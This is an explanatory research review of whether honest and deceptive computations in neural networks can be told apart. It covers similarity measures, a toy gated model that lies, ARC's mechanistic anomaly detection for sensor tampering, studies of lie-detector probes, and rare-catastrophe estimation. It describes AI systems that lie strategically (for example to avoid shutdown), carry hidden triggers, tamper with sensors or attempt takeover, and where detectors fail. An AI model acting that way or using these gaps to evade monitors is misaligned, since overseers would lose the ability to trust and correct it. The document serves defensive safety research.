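Researchers have long compared networks' activations without making variants. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines representational similarity analysis (RSA) so that two networks are similar if they rank pairs of inputs by dissimilarity in the same order. The Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) records how similar each network's activations are for every pair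 of inputs, then compares the resulting tables.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that these measures concern what a linear readout could extract from the activations, and were not intended to show that two networks share a circuit. Activations can differ greatly between networks that compute the same function, and this is clearest in the simplest networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, and no non-linear step between them. If we replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, where *Q* is any invertible matrix, the hidden activations change but the output stays the same, because *Q*⁻¹ undoes *Q*.

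Suppose three inputs have the hidden states (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second and third are both at distance 2 from the first. If *Q* multiplies the first coordinate by 10, those distances become 2 and 20, although the network computes the same function. Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs on the training data. Networks with the same hidden states can also compute different functions if their readout weights differ.

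Hidden activations reflected the task reliably only in solutions that met an extra constraint, such as having the smallest possible weights. Networks needed such solutions to withstand noise in their weights, but not to withstand noisy inputs or generalise well. Similar activations in two trained networks may therefore be evidence of a shared need for robustness to weight noise as well as a shared task.

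*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) is consistent with the example of networks P and Q, even though it argues that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. It defines representational similarity in terms of reconstructing the input, and its guarantee concerns what a readout could do with the activations. Any readout that works on one of these networks would work on the other, but their own readouts use different bits.

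Two researchers could also reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of networks if they used different measures. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that very high linear CKA implies that linear regression can predict one network's activations well from the other's, but that regression can be perfect while CKA is close to zero. The regression distance in Congruity is therefore more lenient than CKA.

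Agreement between measures can mislead too. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked 27 representations similarly, but agreed much less on the 16 that remained after the controls were removed. Much of the agreement had come from the easy contrast between trained models and controls. GPT-2 and Pythia may also be easy to tell apart. Sun and Toneva don't report how well the plain distance between the intact models would have separated the two families, so we can't tell how much the variants helped.

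All of these comparisons depend on which inputs are used. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that was trained to read digits and then taught to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Measures that used only images without the diamond missed this change. The paper proposes tensor similarity, which compares networks through their weights, without data, but works only for networks built with multiplication in place of the usual non-linear functions.

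Tensor similarity gives a perfect score exactly when two networks compute the same function on all inputs, up to a positive scaling factor. By that standard, all the networks we get by varying *Q* are the same, and so are any two algorithms that always agree. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' measure is therefore a stricter test of behaviour, which can expose a hidden trigger but can't separate two ways of computing the same function. Congruity can sometimes separate them, but it can't detect a mechanism that none of its test sentences activates.

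## Which descriptions make honest and deceptive computations distinct?

Congruity and tensor similarity compare whole networks. But a single model uses the same weights to produce honest and deceptive answers, so someone overseeing it has to compare runs instead. They need to know whether the run that produced a new answer is the same kind as the runs they already trust. Whether it is again depends on how we describe the computation, which we can show with a model that has only three variables.

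### A model with a gate

Suppose we ask a model whether last night's backup failed. The variable R is 1 if the model recalls that the backup failed and 0 if it recalls that the backup worked. A gate variable, G, controls the answer, which is R when G is 0 and the opposite of R when G is 1. An answer of 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no".

In the honest run, the backup worked and the gate G is 0, so the model answers "no". In the deceptive run, the backup failed and G is 1, so the model again answers "no". We can then copy G from each run into the other.

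| Run | R | G | Answer | Answer with the other run's G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deceptive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both answers change from "no" to "yes". The first run now ends in a false answer and the second in a true one. So the model had reached the same answer from different internal states, and the gate mattered in both runs. Whether we should count one mechanism or two depends on the description:

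| Description | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output only | The same | One mapping covers both runs, and both answers are 0. |
| R, G and the answer | One mechanism in two states | The same rule computes both answers from different values. |
| Separate paths | Two mechanisms | R affects the answer by a different route in each run. |
| Raw activations | Different, like any two runs | In a large model, some activation changes whenever the input does. |

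The third verdict assumes that the network has separate paths. We can build one that does from two ReLU neurons, max(0, R − G) and max(0, G − R), whose sum is the answer. When G is 0, the first neuron passes on R and the second outputs 0. When G is 1, the first outputs 0 and the second passes on the opposite of R. (These are the hidden neurons of the mismatch network, with R and G as its two bits.)

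In our two runs, both neurons output 0, so a detector that reads only this layer can't distinguish the runs. But we can distinguish them by holding the first neuron at 0 and then changing R. The answer stays at 0 in the honest run and changes to 1 in the deceptive run.

An overseer who compares only outputs will miss the lie, because the two denials are identical. One who compares all the activations will flag the lie, but will also flag a question about a different server. Every new input produces new activations, so this comparison can't tell a lie from an ordinary change in the input.

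The two intermediate descriptions give different numbers of mechanisms, but the overseer could use either because both include the difference that matters. Trusting the second answer because a single mechanism produced both answers would be a mistake. An overseer needs a description that includes the gate, but in a real model nobody has labelled the gate.

### The normal reason

Paul Christiano's proposal for ARC tries to do without the label. He considers a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show, and asks why it so often predicts a picture of a diamond. On data we trust, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but this explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms did not persist. The explanation also fails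 if the robber tampers with the cameras, since they no longer pick up light from the diamond. For any new prediction, we can then ask whether the diamond appears for the normal reason.

To make this a test, we first explain the model's predictions on trusted data in terms of its weights and the inputs. We then find every part of the explanation that accounts for nearly all of those predictions by itself. If any of these parts fails to account for a new prediction, we treat that prediction as suspect.

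Suppose the model predicts a diamond for three reasons. In 70% of the trusted cases nobody tries to steal it, in 29.9% a guard stops the thief, and in 0.1% someone tampers with the cameras. If we require an explanation to cover at least 99.5% of cases, it has to include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering. So a new prediction is suspect if it depends on tampering, but not if it depends on a guard.

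The margin must be larger than the share of tampering in the trusted data, but smaller than the share due to any one good reason. Christiano gives an extreme case in which a billion equally common good reasons produce the behaviour. If the margin is one in a billion, we can leave out any one of them, so even an ordinary prediction looks suspect.

The same test works on the gate. If G is 0 throughout the trusted data, the answers vary only because R varies, so we can explain them all while treating G as a constant. In the deceptive run, that explanation predicts the answer 1, but the model answers 0, so we flag the answer. Christiano argues that this would also catch a model that computes on every input whether to answer honestly, and always does so until it is deployed. The same parts of the model would produce the honest and deceptive answers, but the answers would vary for different reasons.

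In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu applies this to a model that is trained only on the first 40 days and behaves well until day 50. Any explanation of its good behaviour has to rely on the model's date check always giving the same result. When the check gives a different result, the reason for the model's behaviour has changed, even if nobody can tell what the model will do next.

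Whether honest and deceptive computations count as distinct depends on the trusted data. If the model told polite lies in a tenth of the trusted runs, we could no longer explain its answers with a constant gate, and a new lie that used the same gate might be classified as normal.

A larger difficulty is that ARC had no formal definition of an explanation when Christiano proposed the test. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that an explanation must be specific enough to distinguish a model that expects a real face in front of a camera from one that expects somebody to fake the picture. Its deliberately simplified example is a single neuron that represents whether a person is there. Finding that neuron would be the hard part of the explanation, and real models probably have nothing so simple. The plan therefore needs much of what interpretability researchers are already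 trying to achieve, and it also assumes that these two expectations can be distinguished efficiently.

In a comment on the proposal, Ramana Kumar worries that an explanation might still apply after the diamond is gone. The circuits we took to track lasting objects might only have done so on the trusted data. Christiano replies that the test needs just one explanation that covers the trusted data and fails on the new input. He doubts that Kumar's case can occur but doesn't prove that it can't, and he asks for a concrete example.

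### When the reason changes harmlessly

A model can also behave well for a new reason. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, and the model now devises a clever defence against a thief. The diamond stays in the vault for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data, so the test may flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering. Another commenter, Vaniver, points out that a new cure for cancer can't work for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Filan gives the example of a devil who will spare the diamond only if the AI beats him at chess.

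Christiano accepts the problem, and says that in some uses it may be enough to flag unfamiliar cases for people to check. But his main reply is to be more selective about what has to be normal. As Xu puts it, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be in the vault for any reason.

One way to separate honest from deceptive computations is to add a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's example, both sensors detect a diamond in the same half of the trusted cases, because the diamond affects both. If the sensors were independent and each detected a diamond half the time, both would detect one in only a quarter of cases.

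An explanation of the trusted data therefore has to include the link from the diamond to the agreement between the sensors. A clever defence passes the test because it leaves this link in place: the diamond is still there and still affects both sensors. A thief who fakes the camera image and the weight also makes the sensors agree, but by a route so rare in the trusted data that the explanation can omit it. Without that route, the explanation doesn't account for the agreement, so the test flags the theft.

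This answers the objection only if the diamond is the nearest common cause of the two readings. If both sensors report through one computer, a thief who falsifies the computer's record would make the readings agree in the usual way, because the record always caused the agreement. Christiano says only that the idea looks plausible for simple kinds of explanation, and that ARC had mostly set it aside until it understood explanations better.

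### Probes for lies

Most experiments on real models train probes to separate lies from honest answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

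Cooney and colleagues then tested this kind of probe on 31 open-weight models, using trivia questions that each model could answer and prompts that told it to be honest or gave it a reason to lie. They also tested three other detectors. The first is a probe on the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". Another uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked 50 unrelated questions. The last is a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning.

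They also fine-tuned two models to lie without being told to, producing 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One version treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
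|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the lies about gender, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained version probably comes from the fine-tuning. The other two detectors in the table did badly on these lies even when a prompt produced them. A probe can therefore detect lies produced by a prompt but miss the same lies produced by fine-tuning. This is some evidence that the two processes differ, but the probe may also have failed because fine-tuning moved the relevant signal to a place the probe doesn't measure.

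### Lies and honest answers in the same words

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies lies about knowledge, a case that closely resembles the gate example. It uses a benchmark in which a model sometimes denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows, and sometimes says truthfully that it doesn't know. For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 lies and 112 honest denials consisted of exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

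To separate lies from honest answers, the researchers wrote 240 denials into the model's replies, half after questions it could answer and half after questions nobody could answer. They averaged the activations for each half and called the difference between the averages a "knowledge direction". They evaluated this direction with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

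The knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the identical sentences, only modestly above the 0.733 threshold reached by the top 2.5% of random directions. Directions built by contrasting deceptive and honest role-play reached only 0.721, below that threshold, so they did no better than chance. The knowledge direction beat the equivalent threshold clearly on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584). It fell short on Gemma (0.585 against 0.622), where there were only 34 lies to test.

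Some of the signal may come from the questions, because the lies and honest denials answer different ones. A classifier given only the text could sort the questions used to build the direction into those two groups with 95% accuracy.

Even a perfect score would not show that lying uses a different mechanism. In the gate model, if the answer is 0 and R is 1, then G must be 1. A probe that reads only the recalled fact would therefore separate the honest run from the deceptive one without detecting anything about the gate. Likewise, the knowledge direction is meant to read what the model knows, which is enough to identify the lie when the wording of the answer is fixed. If an honest run and a deceptive run give the same answer, they must differ in what the model represents as true, since that is part of what makes one of them a lie.

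If lies had a mechanism of their own, we might expect a probe trained on one kind of lie to work on others. Al Zami and colleagues found that ordinary probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on their training dataset but 0.732 on five others. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model. But all the lies came from prompts that proposed a game of fiction, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt, as the paper acknowledges.

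### Role-play, obedience and falsehood

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the lie from the prompt. They had three models play 15 characters who reject well-known facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and also answer the same questions as ordinary assistants. This gave 8,916 question-and-answer pairs. On Llama, most earlier probes ranked the true answers above the false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

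However, the character's prompt alone revealed which answers were false. So the researchers put the true answers after the character's prompt too, as if the flat-earther had said that the Earth is round. The score of a "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing. The score of a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of a probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt hardly changed.

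Further tests suggested that the failing probes had used following instructions as a sign of honesty. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared the answer "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and the exception had ranked answers backwards in the main experiment.

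Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the model had instructions to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.980 on the original answers and 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It also scored perfectly on their three tests for misleading signals, though they had designed its training data with those signals in mind.

This is good evidence that the models still represent what they would ordinarily assert while playing a character who disagrees. It doesn't show that they have a signal specific to deception, since the probe flags a false statement whether the model is trying to fool someone or playing a part at the user's request. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe to flag both because false claims can harm users in either case.

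### What would count as an example?

To find a signal for deception itself, we would need runs that we can confidently label as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we don't have them. They study strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They find three common reasons to doubt a label.

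The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice has probably learned a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

The model may also be knowingly playing a role. One honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it described its own posture and expression, as if it were writing a scene. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed that the author worked on AI safety.

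Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its answers were honest even though they were false.

These doubts also apply when we train a model to lie, because the training might change its belief or teach it a reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for effects of the belief outside the direct question. Their model that denies knowing the user's gender uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. On new tasks like this, the version based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained belief 78% of the time. The translation is a second sign of the belief that the denial conceals, rather like the pressure plate. It shows that the model has the information, but not why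 the model denies it.

Smith and colleagues argue that without better examples, nobody can check whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones. They don't claim that the detectors will fail.

### Is deception in the mechanism at all?

The gate model treats R and G symmetrically. If we exchange their names, every answer and the result of every intervention stay the same. But when R is 1 and G is 0, the model answers 1, which is honest if the recalled fact is R and a lie if it is G. To tell which, we have to look outside this circuit at what sets the two variables, and find out which one changes with the state of the backup.

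Knowing which variable is the gate doesn't tell us whether the answer is strategic deception. Three models could share this circuit but set the gate to 1 under different conditions. The first does so when the user has asked to play a game of opposites, and the second when the user is called Alice. Only the third is strategically deceptive, because it does so when it expects the truth to get it shut down and expects the user to believe a lie.

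We can separate the last two by changing what the model believes about the user. If we tell it the user has already read the backup logs, a lie would no longer work, so the strategic model should stop lying. The model with the reflex should keep lying as long as the user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues describe the same test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

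No local circuit determines whether a run is deceptive, but a wider one might. We can include in the mechanism whatever represents the listener's beliefs and the answer's likely effects. This is reasonable if we want to explain how the model misleads someone, because what counts as part of a mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained.

Even with the wider boundary, there may be no single mechanism of deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another piece behind it. The program may have no part that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one through a general search for good moves. Similarly, a model could mislead people whenever its planning happened to favour doing so. Each lie would then have a mechanism, but the lies might not all share a mechanism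 that honest answers lack. Smith and colleagues note that current models usually need to write out the plan in their reasoning to carry out complex deception, so these cases do have something in common.

If lies share no machinery, that would be a serious problem for a probe trained on examples of lying, since it can detect a new lie only if the lie resembles the old ones. Christiano's test instead requires an explanation of the trusted answers that doesn't also explain the new lie, so lies need not have anything in common. But if the model tells the truth only when its planning favours the truth, then planning explains the honest answers as well as the lies. Whether the test detects a new lie would then depend on whether we may treat the outcome of that planning as a constant, as we did with the gate.

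## If two mechanisms differ, can an efficient procedure tell which one ran?

Two mechanisms can differ even if nobody can tell in time which one ran. Suppose we have agreed on a description under which a lie and an honest answer come from different mechanisms. An overseer still has to work out which mechanism produced a particular answer, with a reasonable amount of computation.

Every whole number above 1 is either prime or composite (a product of smaller numbers), whether or not we know which. We could classify a 300-digit number by trying every divisor up to its square root, but there are about 10¹⁵⁰ of these, so no computer could finish. A useful procedure has to be efficient, which for numbers means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. For a neural network, the check should ideally take about as much computation as running the network.

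### Christiano's conjecture

Christiano, writing for ARC, conjectured that an efficient procedure can always tell two mechanisms apart if they are distinct enough. ARC also hoped to show that sensor tampering is always a distinct mechanism. Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. For example, a version that covered only very simple circuits might be true but too weak.

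One argument for the conjecture is that it would be odd for a structure inside a circuit to affect the output but leave no trace we could detect. Also, for every function Christiano knew of that could output 1 through either of two clearly distinct mechanisms, there was a known efficient way to tell which one had produced the output.

However, the claim covers every possible circuit, so it has consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and he thought a claim that broad was probably false. The lack of counterexamples is only weak evidence for it. Some calculations also show that a structure exists without identifying it.

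One of his examples uses determinants. Suppose Ann can do either of two jobs and Bob can do only the first. We make a table with a row for each person and a column for each job, and put a random number wherever the person can do the job and a zero elsewhere. If Ann's row is (5, 2) and Bob's is (3, 0), the determinant is 5 × 0 − 2 × 3 = −6. Each product corresponds to one way of giving them different jobs, so a non-zero result guarantees that at least one way exists. With a hundred people and a hundred jobs, a computer can still find the determinant quickly, but we can't tell from the result who should do which job.

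### Why 561 passes a test for primes

Christiano's best candidate for a hard case is the Fermat primality test. To test a number *n*, we pick a random smaller number *a*, raise it to the power *n*, and divide by *n*; *n* passes if the remainder is *a*. For example, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves 3 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves 8 rather than 2 when divided by 15, so 15 fails. The test is fast because we can compute the power by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder at each step. A 300-digit number needs about a thousand squarings and at most as many other multiplications.

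Every prime passes, and almost every number that passes is prime. If a composite number passes for one value of *a*, it usually fails for another. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, composite numbers such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17) that pass for every *a*.

The reason comes from Fermat's little theorem. If *p* is prime and doesn't divide *a*, then *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves 1 when we divide it by *p*, and so does *a* to any multiple of *p* − 1. For the three prime factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560:

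560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when we divide it by 3, 11 or 17, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If one of these primes does divide *a*, it also divides *a*⁵⁶¹, so both remainders are 0. Therefore *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

Christiano states the general condition that *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for every prime *p* that divides *n*. *n* must also have no repeated prime factor. Otherwise 9 would qualify, because its only prime factor is 3, and 2 divides 8. But 9 fails the test, since 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 9. Any number with a repeated prime factor *p* fails when *a* = *p*, because *pⁿ* is a multiple of *p*² and *p* is not.

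A prime meets the condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself and *n* − 1 always divides *n* − 1. A Carmichael number meets it because *p* − 1 happens to divide *n* − 1 for each of its several prime factors *p*. The two kinds of number therefore give the same result for different reasons.

The difference matters when we search for numbers that pass the test and have some other property. Suppose we treat the Fermat test as our definition of "prime" and ask a computer for a prime above 3 that is a multiple of 3. No such prime exists, but if the computer tries every *a*, it will eventually accept 561.

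Christiano worries that an AI system could choose its actions in this way, by searching for one that its model of the world predicts will produce good sensor readings. If tampering with the sensors is easier than doing the job, the search will find tampering, even if the model doesn't distinguish the two. Without that distinction, the system wouldn't be lying, but he still wants to prevent this because the result could be just as bad.

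### Better tests

Efficient tests can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. The Miller–Rabin test checks for square roots of 1 that a prime cannot have. If *x*² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime, the prime divides *x*² − 1, which equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). The prime must then divide *x* − 1 or *x* + 1, so *x* leaves a remainder of either 1 or one less than the prime. A composite number can have other square roots of 1, because some of its factors may divide *x* − 1 and the rest *x* + 1.

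To test whether 561 is prime, we raise a smaller positive integer to the power 560 and find the remainder after dividing by 561. We keep halving the exponent until the remainder is no longer 1 or the exponent is odd. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560.

| Exponent | Remainder with base 2 | Remainder with base 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 1 | 1 |
| 280 | 1 | 1 |
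| 140 | 67 | 1 |
| 70 | not needed | 1 |
| 35 | not needed | 560 |

With base 2, we reach 67. Its square is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 must be composite. We can also find its factors, because 67² − 1 is 66 × 68, and 33 divides 66 while 17 divides 68. With base 50, the first remainder other than 1 is 560, so 561 passes. We therefore repeat the test with several random bases, and a composite number is very likely to fail at least once.

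A randomised version of another test, AKS, replaces *a* in the Fermat test with *a* + *X*, where *X* is a variable. If *n* is prime, (*a* + *X*)ⁿ equals *a* + *X*ⁿ once we ignore multiples of *n*. When *n* is 3, for example, the middle terms of the expansion are 3*a*²*X* and 3*aX*², and both disappear. For 561 with *a* = 1, the coefficient of *X*³ is 29,269,240, not a multiple of 561, so that term remains. The full expansion is too long to compute for a large number, but we can shorten it by treating some small power of *X* as 1. A composite number will still probably fail the shortened test.

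### Existing is not the same as being findable

Because these tests exist, primes and Carmichael numbers are not a counterexample to the conjecture. But someone who had only the Fermat test could not find a better test just by inspecting it.

Readers of Christiano's post pointed out that "distinguishable" can mean two things. An efficient discriminator may exist for a particular model, or we may have an efficient method that takes any model and produces a discriminator for it. The existence of a discriminator doesn't help an overseer who can't find it. For primes, we have the discriminator, but we know of no general method that would have produced it from the Fermat test.

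Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they had a robust one. Christiano points out that a general method for improving the test would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. He suggests trying to describe the better test as a small change to the weaker one, such as an instruction to randomise certain parts. If the change takes fewer parameters to describe than the original test, a training process that found the original might find the change about as quickly. He thinks AKS is the most promising case, but he had no such description, and even a short one might be hard for gradient descent to find.

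Probably no efficient method works on every finished model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, notes that most cryptographers believe "indistinguishability obfuscation" is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equally large programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. If one of two such programs looked for matches and the other for mismatches, like the two small networks that compare bits, the observer couldn't tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

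ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the model during training. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that every training procedure has a matching "explaining" procedure. The explaining procedure receives the same random choices, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and builds an explanation as training builds the network. If explaining takes as long as training, the developer's costs double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe. But an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could have a much harder task than a developer who watched the training.

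### What would count as a counterexample?

Nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely, so people can disagree about whether a proposed counterexample is one.

In one example from cryptography, *n* is the product of two odd primes, and *x* is a number that shares no factor with *n*. For each prime, *x* scores 1 if some square number leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by that prime, and −1 if none does. The two scores are then multiplied. If *n* is 15, the number 4 scores 1 for both 3 and 5, while 2 scores −1 for both, so the product is 1 in each case. Even when the primes are very large, we can calculate the product quickly without knowing them, using a method similar to Euclid's algorithm. But without the primes, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to tell whether a product of 1 came from two 1s or two −1s, and some encryption schemes rely on this.

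A defender of the conjecture could reply that whoever multiplied the primes together can easily tell the cases apart. The conjecture might then hold if it required only that the discriminator be about as easy to find as the function itself. This reply is better than arguing that there is only one mechanism because the quick method never calculates the separate scores. The Fermat test doesn't use a number's factors either, yet Christiano treats primes and Carmichael numbers as two mechanisms.

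We could also make the conjecture true by definition if we called two mechanisms distinct only when an efficient procedure can separate them. ARC would gain nothing from this, because it would still have to show that tampering is distinct in this sense, which is the original problem. A critic could also rig the definition to make the conjecture false, by counting any hard-to-compute fact about the input as a difference in mechanism. Christiano recognises the danger of redrawing categories to avoid an awkward example. People's purposes can legitimately affect how they distinguish mechanisms, as they do with diseases, but they should settle the definition before they look at the examples.

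In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that ARC can find a suitable definition of a model's usual reasons. He thinks a narrow definition would flag harmless novelties, while a broad one might miss a betrayal if the model behaves well and betrays us for the same reason, to gain power.

ARC has sometimes avoided the question by assuming a slow model that everyone trusts. An answer from a faster model is then anomalous if the slow model would have answered differently, and the task is to detect this without running the slow model. This makes the question more precise, but Matolcsi doubts that the question becomes easier. A good chess program and a search of every possible game will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how we would match the program's activations with parts of the search.

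### If the conjecture is false

If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, most other approaches to aligning AI also have a serious problem. ARC had earlier looked for ways to reward a model for answering honestly, but gradient descent can't teach a model to report a difference that no efficient procedure can detect. Interpretability can help us find a discriminator that we don't know how to train for, but only if one exists.

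Christiano concludes that any solution that keeps working as AI improves would need to use some further fact about tampering or about how capable systems make decisions. He also thinks that people might cope without one for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems. He lists three fallbacks:

- **Make tampering harder than the task.** Engineers could install many redundant sensors and use AI to look for weaknesses in them. But if a reading is just whatever ends up in a data centre, an AI that took control could rewrite it. He also finds it frightening to rely on physical defences against systems that would tamper if they could.
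- **Make accidental tampering impossible.** Researchers would then have to show that any system that tampers deliberately can itself tell tampering from honest work. He sees this as the main obstacle, because a system might be able to propose successful actions without making that distinction.
- **Assume that the AI knows what is going on.** Researchers would need to define "knows", detect any tampering that the AI knows about, and check that it understands its situation well enough for this to work.

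ARC has also considered detecting tampering by deleting some of an AI's steps, since half-finished tampering tends to look incoherent. If we delete half the steps by which an AI fakes camera images of a diamond, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. If the AI was guarding the diamond instead, deleting half its steps may let a thief take it, but the cameras will still agree with each other. Matolcsi considers the idea clever but points out that it may fail if the AI hires people to do the tampering. The test could also implicate an honest AI that protects the cameras from a thief, because deleting half of its work would let the thief fake half of the images.

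### ARC's programme in 2026

By 2026, ARC was working mainly on estimating how often a model will behave catastrophically, rather than on identifying which mechanism produced a particular answer. Its researchers hope to watch training for new structure, use that structure to improve the estimate, and then train the model to lower the estimate. In its overview, ARC describes detecting anomalous mechanisms as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner", and says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

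We usually estimate how often something happens by running many random samples, but this is impractical for very rare failures. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so estimating its probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If we know how the conditions combine, we can estimate each one's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

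ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a "mechanistic" estimator can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. Such an estimator works from the network's structure and never assumes that the network will behave the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose its starting estimate of a network's average output is 0. If it then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time, it should raise the estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, unless it has an explanation that covers the other inputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its researchers think they agree on the meaning well enough to guide their work.

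So far, the clearest success is with networks that have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of activations for each layer in turn. It tracks the average activations, how activations vary together and, for greater accuracy, how their distribution departs from a bell curve.

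On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. The researchers also prove that for wide enough networks of a fixed depth, with polynomial activation functions and a small enough permitted error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. These are advances in estimation, but the networks are random and untrained, so the results don't show that the approach can handle the structure that training creates. ARC's contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds, also uses random networks.

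*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes ARC's work as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. The second bet raises the same difficulty as improving on the Fermat test. ARC can't yet fully explain even the AlgZoo models, which are very small networks.

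He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His earlier 20% was about a separate question, whether a mathematical claim is true. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

Even if ARC succeeds, its estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over. In the comments on his announcement, Christiano explains that we could instead estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if we investigated an incident. This estimate should rise sharply when the model begins a takeover attempt, unless the takeover would be so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. To catch that case, ARC would have to ask what caused the investigators' observations, which again requires telling apart two mechanisms that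 look the same from outside.
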